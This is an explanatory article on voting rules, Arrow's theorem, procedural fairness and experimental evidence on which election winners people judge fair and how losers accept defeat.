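# Perceived Fairness and Public Legitimacy of Alternative Voting Rules

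## What makes a voting rule fair or legitimate in the public's eyes

A voting rule, or aggregation rule, is a procedure that turns many people's ballots into one collective decision. Countries use voting rules to elect presidents, clubs use them to elect treasurers, and some AI developers now use them to combine public opinions about how their systems should behave. The choice of rule matters because two rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Mathematicians have disagreed since the eighteenth century about which rule is best. Economists, political scientists and psychologists also study which rules ordinary people consider fair, and whether a rule's perceived fairness affects losers' willingness to accept the result.

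### Five ballots, two winners

Suppose five voters must choose among options A, B and C. Two rank A over B over C, and the other three rank C over A over B.

Under plurality, the most widely used rule, each voter names one option and the option named most often wins. C wins with three votes to A's two. Ranked-choice voting uses the whole ranking. If no option has a majority of first places, the option with the fewest is eliminated and each of its ballots transfers to the next remaining option on that ballot. This repeats until an option has a majority of the remaining ballots. C has a majority from the start, so it wins again. C is also the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. It beats both A and B by three to two. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, argued in the 1780s that such an option ought to win.

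His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed. The Borda rule gives points that fall by equal steps from first place to last, so with three options a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A wins with 7 points, 2 from each of two voters and 1 from each of the other three. C gets 6, all from its three supporters, and B gets 2. The Borda rule is a scoring rule, which means it gives points for each place in a voter's ranking and elects the option with the most points. Plurality is also a scoring rule, with 1 point for first place and 0 for the rest.

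Approval voting lets voters approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Voters' rankings of the options do not by themselves determine the winner.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (votes) | 2 | 0 | 3 | C |
| Ranked-choice (first places, first count) | 2 | 0 | 3 | C |
| Borda (points) | 7 | 2 | 6 | A |
| Approval, if voters approve only their favorite | 2 | 0 | 3 | C |
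| Approval, if voters approve their top two | 5 | 2 | 3 | A |

In evaluative voting, also known as score voting, voters grade each option on a numerical scale and the highest total wins. Suppose five voters use a scale from 0 to 10. The first two give A 10 and C 0, and the other three give C 10. C then has 30 points, and A has 20 plus whatever C's supporters gave it. If they gave A an average of 4, A wins with 32. If they gave it an average of 3, C wins by one point, even though every voter ranks the options the same way in both cases. Other rules suit other tasks. The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter an equal part of a budget to spend on projects they support, while quadratic voting requires n squared credits to cast n votes on one option.

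A majority of the five voters put C first, which is a strong argument for electing C. But two voters put C last, while nobody puts A last. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) connect this disagreement to the position of minorities. They argue that a society whose institutions follow Condorcet's criterion exposes itself to what John Stuart Mill called the tyranny of the majority, and that one that follows Borda's protects minorities better.

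"Compromise" can mean two things here. Foley and Maskin (2025), a law professor and an economist who favor electing the Condorcet winner, point out that when candidates and voters line up from left to right, the Condorcet winner is the middle voter's favorite. They consider that candidate the compromise. A supporter of the Borda rule would instead look for the candidate ranked reasonably high on everyone's ballot. Both definitions lead to the same candidate in many elections, but not with the five ballots above.

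With more voters the rules can scatter further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality elects A with eight first-place votes, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. Ranked-choice voting eliminates D and then C, whose six ballots go to B, and B beats A 13 to 8. But C is the Condorcet winner, beating B 11 to 10 head-to-head and A and D by wider margins.

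Such cases also occur in real elections. In August 2022, Mary Peltola, a Democrat, won a special election under ranked-choice voting for Alaska's only seat in the US House of Representatives. Foley and Maskin show from the ballots that Nick Begich, the less extreme of two Republicans, would have beaten either rival head-to-head.

### Why no rule settles the matter

Theorists compare voting rules using axioms, which are formal requirements that a rule may satisfy or violate, such as treating all voters alike. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all of the following conditions. The procedure must work whatever rankings people hold, and it must always order the options from better to worse, without cycles. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must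 agree. No single person's preferences may always prevail. Finally, the collective order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence, but it can produce a cycle. If three voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda rule never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. If the three C supporters in the earlier five-ballot example move A from second place to last, A has 4 points, B has 5 and C has 6, so C wins instead of A, even though no voter has changed their mind about A against C. The example also shows why critics worry about tactical voting under the Borda rule, since the three voters can get their favorite elected by ranking A lower than they truly would.

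Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" rather than self-evident truths, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The independence condition has drawn the most criticism. The political scientist Gerry Mackie used the 2000 American presidential election to argue against it. The condition excludes voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from the public's choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore, even though Nader was also running. Excluding their opinions of someone who was not a candidate, such as Abraham Lincoln, seems right. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the condition is unjustifiably strong and that a modified version removes the impossibility.

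Grading the options is another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, because his framework admits only rankings. If everyone grades the options and the collective order follows each option's median grade, suitably restated versions of all Arrow's conditions can hold. This depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by the same grade. When their standards differ widely, a similar impossibility result applies. Grading can also make the Condorcet winner lose, as it did in the evaluative count above when C's supporters were generous to A.

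The theorem may matter less in practice, because circles seem to be rare. Foley and Maskin cite a count of 185 American ranked-choice elections between 2002 and 2022 in which no candidate won a majority of first-choice votes. All but two had a Condorcet winner. Condorcet's criterion is therefore usable in most elections, but nobody is obliged to adopt it. Every available rule gives up something that some reasonable person wants, and specialists disagree about what to give up. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention an informal vote among 22 voting theorists on 18 rules, in which approval voting came first and ranked-choice voting second.

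Ambuehl and Bernheim are wary of breaking the tie by asking the public which axioms it cares about. Axioms are often hard for non-specialists to follow, and Arrow's result means that people might sincerely endorse a set of axioms that no rule can satisfy.

### Believing a rule is rightful, and its being so

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or procedure is rightful and that they should accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this descriptive notion to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that every system of authority rests on belief, whether it comes from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality. A decision or procedure has normative legitimacy if it is actually rightful, whatever people believe. Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy. Voters may accept a rule because it is old, even if it treats some of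 them badly, or distrust a rule with excellent formal properties because they cannot follow the count.

The two are related, though. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that a power relationship is legitimate when people's own beliefs can justify it, and that their believing in it is not enough. The objection also applies to voting rules. Someone may approve of plurality and also believe that a candidate whom most voters like least should never win. Those beliefs conflict in the election with 21 voters, and a survey only about whether plurality is fair will record just the first.

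Fairness divides in a similar way. Procedural fairness concerns how a group made a decision. The result can be unfair even when the procedure is fair, as when a perfectly honest vote takes money from the poorest. Both kinds of fairness differ from outcome favorability, which is researchers' term for how closely a decision matches what the person judging it wanted, whether for selfish or generous reasons.

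Losers' consent is the acceptance of a decision as legitimate by those who wanted a different one, which is distinct from liking the rule that produced it. When plurality elects C, for example, the two A supporters can think that the count treated everyone equally, that the result is bad for them, that the Borda rule would be better, and that C should still take office. A researcher who asks them only one question will learn about only one of these opinions.

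### What the surveys ask

Studies of procedural fairness usually ask people directly whether a process was fair. *Process vs. Outcome* (Werner and Marien, 2020) analyzed twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden, most of them about invented local decisions. In the Dutch experiments, some participants watched a short cartoon in which a forum of 40 randomly chosen inhabitants made the decision, and others watched one in which the mayor and councilors made it. One version of the questionnaire asked participants to rate the fairness of the decision-making process from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), and then asked whether it was good, just and appropriate. Another asked whether they agreed that "The process was fair" and that "People like me could influence the decision". These last two items measure different things, since a person can find a process fair and still feel that it gave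 people like them no influence.

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) measured acceptance in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* by asking, "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" This comes closer to measuring losers' consent, if the researcher knows which outcome the respondent wanted beforehand. The answer is still only a statement of intent, and the question combines acceptance and compliance, although people obey many decisions they consider illegitimate. Some election surveys ask more specifically whether respondents would accept a particular result and whether they would join a protest against it.

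Measuring support for a voting rule requires a separate question, typically whether respondents would like to use the rule in future elections or which of several rules they prefer. Cross-country research mostly relies on a much broader question about how satisfied people are with the way democracy works in their country. The winner–loser gap is the difference in satisfaction between people who voted for the winning side and those who voted for the losing side. A scandal or a recession can change satisfaction with democracy even when the voting rule stays the same.

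People's ratings of how fair a procedure is also depend on whether they got the decision they wanted. The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome* reports fairness ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In a Dutch experiment about opening a reception center for asylum seekers, the question was only about the process, yet getting the preferred decision raised the rating by 0.13, compared with 0.09 for using a citizens' forum. In a Swedish experiment with 1,001 adults, winning raised the rating by 0.26 and a more participatory process raised it by 0.12. The process had the larger effect in a Dutch experiment about whether to spend money on police or on social workers, where the forum added 0.24 and winning only 0.04.

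Fairness ratings therefore partly reflect whether people won, to a degree that varies with the issue. A better test compares losers under one procedure with losers under another. In the asylum-center experiment, losers rated the process 0.09 higher on an index of all four fairness questions when the forum had decided. The difference is modest, but disappointment at losing cannot explain it, because both groups had lost.

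People may think a procedure is fair and still not accept defeat under it. Procedural justice theory holds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they consider the procedure fair. The Amsterdam Centre for European Studies (ACES, 2022) describes a survey about the weedkiller glyphosate in which respondents were more willing to accept a hypothetical ruling against their wishes if it came from a procedure they supported. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that whether people get the decision they want matters far more than the procedures a government can choose between. Both can be right, because a procedure that people like may make defeat easier to accept without coming close to making up for it.

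### Kinds of evidence

The simplest design shows people a set of ballots and asks who should win. People then don't have to work out what a rule implies, which is difficult. Even with five voters and three options, Ambuehl and Bernheim count 42 essentially different combinations of rankings. They suspect that people might reject an appealing rule after seeing the outcomes it produces. In their version, participants chose outcomes for other people, knowing that any choice might take effect for a real group. Such judgments are limited because a table of preferences leaves out the parties, the campaign and the participants' own stake in the result.

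Laboratory experiments can give participants a stake in the outcome by letting them choose the rule that will determine their own payments. Sometimes participants choose behind a veil of ignorance, before learning how the rule will affect them. But small sums and artificial groups are a poor substitute for political loyalties that people have held for years.

In field trials, researchers invite voters at a real election to fill in a second ballot under another voting rule. These voters are choosing among candidates they care about, but they are volunteers, and their second ballots don't affect who takes office.

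Surveys of people who have voted under a new rule in a real election avoid that problem. Their main weakness is that respondents know who won, so an opinion about the rule may be an opinion about the winner. Survey experiments can help by varying the result. In *Are voters' views about proportional outcomes shaped by partisan preferences*, Blais, Sevi and Plescia (2021) asked respondents during a real election to react to six possible results, some closer than others to proportional representation. Under that system, parties get seats roughly in proportion to their votes.

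Cross-national studies compare how content election losers are under different electoral systems. They cover many real defeats, but countries with different electoral systems also differ in wealth, parties and experience of democracy, and any of these could explain a difference in how content losers are.

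## Why people accept decisions that go against them

Procedural justice theory began in the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared ways of settling legal disputes. They found that people considered a procedure fairer when it let them state their views and argue their case, even if the result went against them. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, trace the field to that finding. Researchers have since disagreed about why having a say matters and how much it matters compared with winning.

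### Control over the process and over the decision

Thibaut and Walker explained their results in terms of two kinds of control. Process control is a disputant's influence over which evidence and arguments come up, and decision control is direct influence over the outcome. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) uses this distinction to sort familiar procedures. People who bargain keep both kinds of control. In mediation they give up some control of the process but can still refuse a settlement. In an adversarial trial, where each side presents its own case to a judge, they give up only decision control, while in a trial where the judge runs the whole inquiry, they give up both.

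In an early experiment with five procedures, people liked the adversarial trial best and bargaining least, whichever side they were on, so they did not simply want as much control as possible. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, recount the experiment in *Procedure* (1976). They expected the most popular procedures to be those that give disputants control of the evidence and a third party control of the decision. On this account, losers accept a result because they have already made their best case, and so have less reason to think that a fuller hearing would have changed it.

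Self-interest still affected people's preferences in the early experiment. Participants whom the evidence favored liked procedures that gave the third party a lot of control more than their opponents did. Those who did not yet know which side the evidence would favor chose procedures they thought would help the weaker side, as long as both sides could be heard.

People also act on the wish to be heard. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to reduce the load on its courts by sending smaller car-accident claims to arbitration, where either side could reject the result of a short hearing. MacCoun, who worked on the evaluation, reports that private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases because people who would otherwise have settled took the hearing instead. Litigants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money.

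### Leventhal's criteria

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, starting from decisions about who gets what, such as pay, proposed that people judge a procedure by six criteria. *Organizational Justice*, a review of research on fairness, names consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability and ethicality. The sixth is representativeness. Leventhal did not write about voting rules, and the right-hand column below applies his criteria to elections.

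| Criterion | Requirement | In an election |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment for everyone, every time | Every ballot counts in the same way |
| Bias suppression | Decision-makers keep their own interests out | Officials with no stake in the result run the count |
| Accuracy | The decision rests on good information | Ballots record what voters want, and the count is correct |
| Correctability | People can get errors put right | Recounts and appeals |
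| Representativeness | The procedure considers everyone affected | No group's wishes drop out of the count |
| Ethicality | The procedure respects moral standards | No bribery or intimidation |

A loser who finds that an election met these criteria can attribute the defeat to other people's opinions rather than to cheating or error. But most of the criteria distinguish well-run elections from badly run ones, and an honest count under plurality, ranked-choice voting or the Borda rule can satisfy them equally well. Accuracy and representativeness may do more to distinguish between the rules themselves. Plurality, for example, records only each voter's favorite option. But calling that inaccurate requires deciding which facts about voters' wishes are relevant, which is what Condorcet and Borda disagreed about.

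### Standing in the group

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a more social explanation, that people treat procedures as evidence of whether the group regards them as full members. According to Lind and colleagues, people judge an authority on whether it considers their needs and tries to be fair (trust in benevolence), whether it treats them with dignity (status recognition), and whether it bases its decisions on an open and accurate assessment of the facts (neutrality). If this explanation is right, losers who have been treated with respect can accept a decision because they have kept their place in the group.

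Lind and colleagues asked 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong to recall a recent dispute and rate how it was handled. Students who felt they had been heard also tended to find the procedure fair, and the three judgments appeared to account for that link. In a second study, status recognition was more strongly linked to perceived fairness among American students than among Japanese ones. These findings are correlations from disputes between individuals, so they may not apply to national elections.

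A cleaner test is to let people speak when they can no longer influence the decision. If people value a say only for its possible influence, speaking then should not make the procedure seem fairer. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tried this in 1990 with 179 undergraduates. An experimenter set a goal for a task the students were about to do. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterward, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterward and then those who never spoke. A feeling of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking, which suggests that people value a say both for its possible influence and for other reasons. However, the students had no opponents, and they rated fairness, not whether they would accept a defeat.

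If being heard makes people feel better about a decision that is already final, an authority can win acceptance by holding hearings with no intention of listening. MacCoun warns that people's desire for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation. A procedure can therefore gain perceived legitimacy without gaining normative legitimacy.

### How much procedure matters beside winning

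Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from people with real money at stake. Lind and three colleagues studied litigants in federal courts in nine American states who could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. MacCoun reports that acceptance was more strongly associated with how fair litigants thought the procedure was (standardized coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

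But 0.47 measures the effect of *believing* that a procedure was fair, not how much acceptance a court or government would gain by changing the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues make this their main criticism. When they surveyed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness in 2009, they found only 52 that experimentally changed the procedure itself, and only three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

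Their own project compared procedures in 27 experiments in Sweden, 18 with written scenarios and nine in school classes. In one scenario experiment, 312 adults recruited among travelers at Gothenburg's central station considered a ban on religious symbols in schools. They first gave their opinion of it, then read that either a local referendum or expert administrators had approved or rejected it.

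Deciding by referendum rather than by experts raised perceived fairness by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from the bottom to the top of that scale was associated with a 0.378 increase in willingness to accept the decision, also measured from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two gives a 0.108 gain in acceptance through perceived fairness. A small negative effect through other routes reduced the total gain to 0.097. Getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by 0.397. Most of that effect was direct, but 0.074 of it came about because winners also thought the procedure was fairer.

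The other experiments gave similar results. The first two rows of the table are simple averages of the published estimates. The third comes from the Swedish survey of 1,001 adults mentioned earlier, which was about a ban on begging.

| Comparison | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance | Effect of getting the preferred decision on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote instead of experts (8 experiments) | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
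| Direct vote instead of representatives (7 experiments) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Referendum instead of local council (1,001 adults) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

On the original seven-point scale, a direct vote raised acceptance by about a third of a point, and getting the preferred decision raised it by about two points. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as "about twice as strong" as that of the procedure, but this understates their own estimates. In the first 15 experiments, it was nearly six times as strong on average. The outcome had a statistically significant effect on acceptance in all 27 experiments, and the procedure did in seven of them.

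In the school experiments, each class received real money, equivalent to about $290 on average, and decided whether to give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. Letting students discuss the choice before a direct vote did not make the vote seem fairer. In some classes, the experimenters cheated by siding with the losing option and forcing a second vote. Students in classes with an honest vote were more willing to accept the decision, by 0.135, although being on the winning side had a larger effect (0.249).

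These 27 experiments are not fully independent, because they come from 12 rounds of data collection and some participants count in more than one comparison. Most participants were also Swedish high school students. The survey of 1,001 adults is a useful check on both problems, and procedure mattered even less there.

### What defenders of the theory can say

Defenders can answer that acceptance of one decision is the wrong thing to measure. In *Governing amid Diversity* (1994), Tyler studied whether fair procedures protect the standing of the institution that made the decision. In a telephone experiment, 502 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area heard about a congressional committee considering federal aid to hospitals that perform abortions. Tyler varied whether the committee represented all points of view or mostly one side, whether people had a voice in its proceedings, and what it decided.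 He tested whether a fair procedure made respondents more willing to vote for members of Congress who had backed a decision they disliked. Another 502 people, 30% of them African American, took part in a similar experiment about job training for disadvantaged African Americans.

Tyler concludes from these experiments and a survey that judgments about procedure affect the legitimacy of Congress. People of different ethnicity, income and ideology also used the same criteria to judge whether a procedure was fair, which matters if people who agree on little else are to accept a procedure. However, Tyler mentions an experiment by political scientist Jeffery Mondak in which fairer procedures did not increase the legitimacy of the US Supreme Court.

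Esaiasson and colleagues do not rule out Tyler's position. They limit their claim to specific policy decisions and allow that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over the long term. They also concede that perceived fairness and acceptance are closely related attitudes, and that acceptance may influence perceived fairness, although their model assumes only the reverse.

A second reply is that a government can give everyone a fairer procedure but cannot give everyone the decision they want, so procedure and outcome are not real alternatives. The government needs to know how much a better procedure helps the people who lose. In Werner and Marien's asylum-center experiment, the citizens' forum raised losers' fairness ratings by 0.09. If acceptance rises by about 0.4 for each unit of perceived fairness, as in the Swedish experiments, the forum would raise losers' acceptance by roughly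 0.04. This is a rough calculation that combines results from two countries, but it suggests a small, real benefit.

Some psychologists have proposed that fair procedures help most when the outcome is bad, which would strengthen losers' consent. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for this pattern in their data but did not find it. It may also be hard to convince losers that a procedure was fair to them. In separate research on how politicians respond to citizens, Esaiasson found that listening and explaining made people more willing to accept a decision as long as they believed the politicians had paid attention, but people who had lost on the policy rarely believed this.

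### From courtrooms to voting rules

These experiments provide very little evidence on whether people accept defeat more readily under one voting rule than another. Many compare a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives. Others vary conditions such as whether people can speak beforehand or whether the authority is neutral. The Swedish experiments could hardly have compared voting rules, because they offered only two options, such as a ban or no ban. With two options, plurality, ranked-choice voting and the Borda rule all choose the one with more supporters.

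A few studies come closer. Two of the Swedish experiments compared secret with open voting. The choice didn't affect acceptance in either, but it did affect perceived fairness in one. In American research that MacCoun describes, citizens considered the traditional 12-person jury, which must be unanimous, fairer and more accurate than smaller juries or juries that can convict without unanimity. For trivial cases such as shoplifting, they preferred something quicker. These citizens were judging a decision rule, but they were members of the general public, not people whom a jury had convicted. The political scientist Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues reported in 2019 that turnout, the size of the majority, and whether people liked the result all affected how willing Norwegians were to see a referendum on European Union membership followed. People may therefore want more than a bare majority for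 some decisions, which is at least a preference about how to count votes.

More specific predictions have to come from the theory. A single voter in a large election has almost no control over the decision, even though voters as a group control it completely. Each voter does control their own ballot, and can express more by ranking or grading the candidates than by marking only one name. If expression has a value of its own, as the 1990 experiment suggests, people should find ranked-choice voting, the Borda rule and evaluative voting somewhat fairer than plurality. There is reason to doubt that the difference would be large, since discussion added nothing in the Swedish school classes once students had a vote, and a more detailed ballot may not add much either.

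Lind and Tyler's explanation is relevant to voters who support minor candidates. Under plurality, their ballots don't affect the contest between the two leading candidates. Under ranked-choice voting, their ballots can transfer to one of the leaders, which these voters might take as a sign that their opinions count. But they have to understand the transfer to see it that way, and a count that seems hard to follow could damage trust in its neutrality.

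If outcomes matter most, the choice of voting rule matters too, because different rules disappoint different numbers of people. Suppose that getting the preferred result raises acceptance by 0.34, as it did on average in the Swedish experiments with direct votes and experts. A rule that satisfies 60 voters out of 100 instead of 50 would then raise average acceptance by 0.034, which is more than half of the increase from having a direct vote at all.

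How much losers dislike the winner may matter even more. Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026), in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, showed 5,370 German adults invented but plausible election results, each with the parties' seats and a governing coalition. Respondents rated the acceptability of 55% of the results below the midpoint of a 0–10 scale. For 23% of the results, they rated their likelihood of joining a protest above the midpoint. The performance of the party they most disliked predicted their answers even better than that of their favorite party. Green supporters' average acceptability rating was 5.52 when the far-right Alternative for Germany was outside the government and 2.46 when it was in. Formal features, such as whether the chancellor came from the largest party, made little or no difference.

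The German results all come from one electoral system, so they cannot show how people would react to a different rule. They do suggest that a rule might affect acceptance by changing who wins. In the earlier example with 21 voters, 13 rank the plurality winner, A, last, but nobody ranks B (the ranked-choice winner) or C (the Condorcet winner) last. If people resist defeat mainly when they strongly dislike the winner, B or C should meet less resistance than A, even among voters who have no opinion about how the votes were counted.

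## Who ordinary people think should win

In several experiments, researchers showed people how a group ranked some options and asked which one the group should get. The respondents had no stake in the result, so they couldn't favor their own side. The researchers then worked out which voting rules would have produced the same answers.

### Seven voters, four possible winners

Sertel and Kara, in *Selecting a Social Choice Rule*, looked for sets of rankings on which four voting rules all disagree. The smallest such sets with four options have seven voters. This is one of them:

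| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, D, B |
| 2 | B, D, A, C |
| 1 | C, D, B, A |
| 1 | D, C, B, A |

Plurality elects A, which has three first places. Under plurality with a runoff, the two options with the most first places go to a second round. A and B advance, and B wins four to three because the last two voters both prefer B to A.

C wins under the majoritarian compromise, a rule that Sertel introduced in 1986. An option wins if a majority of voters put it first. If no option has a majority, the rule adds second places to the count, then third places, until at least one option reaches a majority. If several reach it at the same time, the one with the highest count wins. Here no option has the four first places needed for a majority. Counting first and second places, C has five, D has four, A has three and B has two.

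The Borda rule, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first through fourth place, elects D with 12 points. A and C have 11 each, and B has 8.

Sertel and Kara gave 288 students at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul four sets of rankings of this kind. The students said which option each group should adopt "taking an impartial view", which one it should especially avoid, and why. They gave 1,090 valid answers about which option to adopt.

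| Rule that elects the option | Students would adopt it | Students would avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 45% | 3% |
| Majoritarian compromise | 43% | 4% |
| Plurality | 10% | 39% |
| Plurality with a runoff | 2% | 54% |

The Borda rule's narrow lead overstates support for its method. In every set of rankings, the Borda winner was also the only option that no voter ranked last, and about 60% of the answers in its favor gave that as the reason. Only 23% involved adding up points, so 112 answers deliberately followed Borda's method, the same number as matched plurality.

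The number of voters who rank an option last also explains most of the answers about what to avoid. The four rules disagree on only three sets of seven rankings, if sets that differ only in the names of the voters and options are counted as one. These three sets differ in how many voters rank the plurality winner and the runoff winner last.

| Set of rankings | Voters ranking plurality winner last | Students who would avoid it | Voters ranking runoff winner last | Students who would avoid it |
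|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 7 | 5% | 3 of 7 | 90% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 40% | 2 of 7 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 of 7 | 72% | 1 of 7 | 22% |

The plurality winner had three first places in both the first and third sets, but support for adopting it fell from 19% in the first to 4% in the third. The students therefore seem to have had little objection to an option with many first places unless a large part of the group ranked it last.

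Sertel and Kara ran no statistical tests. They also had an interest in the result, since one of the rules was Sertel's own, but they didn't tell the students who was behind the experiment.

These rankings can't be used to judge support for Condorcet's criterion, because none of the sets has a Condorcet winner. In the example above, A beats C by five to two, C beats D by four to three, and D beats A by four to three. Giritligil Kara and Sertel (2005), in *Does majoritarian approval matter in selecting a social choice rule?*, addressed this with another 288 students and new sets of rankings, each with a Condorcet winner. In every set, the majoritarian compromise elected an option other than the Condorcet winner.

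One study tested whether students' support for a winner depends on a majority of voters ranking it in the top half of the options, which means first or second when there are four. The majoritarian compromise always elects such an option, but the Borda rule and Condorcet's method sometimes don't. Students were significantly more likely to support the Borda winner, or the Condorcet winner (the option that beats every rival one-to-one), when a majority ranked it in the top half.

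### How much a second choice is worth

The students in Istanbul judged imaginary groups, but Ambuehl and Bernheim recruited 405 Swiss students as "planners" whose decisions could affect real people. Each planner chose among three ways of dividing five online tasks, such as labeling images and filtering hate speech, among five workers, who had already said which tasks they preferred. One planner in four had a real group among the sets of rankings they saw, but none knew which set it was. Planners saw the three options as geometric symbols, so they could not overrule a worker because they disagreed with that worker's taste in tasks.

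With three options, one number, *s*, describes any scoring rule. A first place earns 1 point, a last place earns 0, and a middle place earns *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. The rule is plurality if *s* is 0, Borda if it is 0.5, and antiplurality, which elects the option with the fewest last places, if it is 1. When *s* is above 0.5, moving an option from last to middle on someone's ballot adds more points than moving it from middle to first. A planner who prefers a high *s* therefore cares more about avoiding people's last choices than about giving them their first.

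Suppose four voters rank C over B over A, and one ranks A over B over C. If first place earns 1 point, second place *s* points and last place 0, then C gets 4 points, A gets 1 and B gets 5*s*, so B beats C only if *s* exceeds 0.8. Of the planners, 29% chose B and 70% chose C.

Ambuehl and Bernheim used 17 sets of rankings, each of which helps narrow down a planner's *s* or distinguish scoring rules from other rules. In the five sets below, a majority of voters put C first, which also makes C the Condorcet winner. The top row is the earlier example with five ballots.

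| Rankings of the five voters | Compromise option | It beats C if *s* is above | Planners choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ABC, 3 CAB | A | 0.33 | 86% |
| 1 ABC, 3 CBA, 1 BAC | B | 0.5 | 75% |
| 2 ABC, 3 CBA | B | 0.6 | 61% |
| 1 ABC, 3 CBA, 1 BCA | B | 0.67 | 39% |
| 1 ABC, 4 CBA | B | 0.8 | 29% |

So most planners would overrule a three-to-two majority when the alternative is acceptable enough to everyone, but few would overrule one of four to one. The option they chose in the third row is nobody's favorite.

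Ambuehl and Bernheim then matched each planner to the rule that best fitted all 17 choices. The best match was a scoring rule with *s* above 0.5 for 62.5% of planners. The two most common matches were the Borda rule and scoring rules with *s* above 0.8, which together covered between 30% and 40% of planners. Plurality was the best match for 1%, runoff rules for 4.7% and Condorcet's method for fewer than 5%. The Condorcet share rose to 10.6% when Ambuehl and Bernheim counted every possible rule that elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The assigned rule fitted all 17 choices for 42% of planners, and on average planners behaved as if they had chosen at random in fewer than two of them.

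The planners also saw some sets of four options, including this one:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | B, A, C, D |
| 1 | B, C, D, A |
| 1 | C, D, A, B |

A is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by three to two. But A and B each have two first places and one last place, and B's other two places are both seconds, while A's are a second and a third. Any scoring rule that gives more points for second place than for third therefore ranks B above A. 69% of planners chose B and 21% chose A. Only 11.6% chose the Condorcet winner both here and in a similar set, and some of them may have been following other rules.

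### Reading strength of feeling into a ranking

A ranking doesn't record how much more someone likes their first choice than their second. Planners might favor compromise because they guess at this difference. Ambuehl and Bernheim tested this explanation by removing an option that hardly anybody wanted.

In the original set, three voters rank B over A over C, one ranks A over B over C, and one ranks A over C over B. B has more first places than A, but one voter ranks B last and nobody ranks A last. Planners saw three versions of this set at different points in the experiment: the original, one with C unavailable but still shown in the rankings, and one with only A and B.

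| What planners saw | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| All three options available | 63% | 37% |
| C unavailable but still in the rankings | 57% | 43% |
| C absent from the rankings | 1% | 99% |

Three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B in every version. Making C unavailable while keeping it in the rankings had no statistically significant effect. When the rankings left C out, nearly everyone chose B, the majority's preference. The likely explanation is that planners saw C as a bad option and took the fifth voter's ranking of B below C as a sign of strong dislike of B.

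Arrow's independence condition forbids exactly this kind of reasoning, but most of these planners behaved as though they agreed with its critics.

Guesses about strength of feeling are only part of the explanation. Ambuehl and Bernheim also asked planners to estimate the lowest pay that workers would accept for their first-, second- and third-ranked tasks. From each planner's estimates, they calculated the *s* that a planner who wanted only to maximize the total monetary value to the workers would use. They repeated this for a second kind of decision, in which planners chose which Swiss political party would receive a 30-franc donation on behalf of five citizens.

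Across both kinds of decision, planners whose estimates implied a higher *s* tended to use a higher one, but the relationship was weak. An increase of 1 in the implied *s* went with an increase of about 0.17 in the *s* they used, and for the work tasks alone the relationship was not statistically significant. Planners' estimates for the two kinds of decision were unrelated, yet those who favored compromise when assigning tasks usually also favored it when choosing a party. This suggests that people also care about ranks for their own sake, and dislike giving anyone their last choice however much money it costs that person. In their December 2024 revision, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that ranks matter for both reasons.

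The subject of the decision made some difference. On the seven sets of rankings used in both parts of the experiment, the share of planners with an *s* above 0.5 was 13.6 percentage points lower for party donations than for work tasks.

### Beyond the student laboratory

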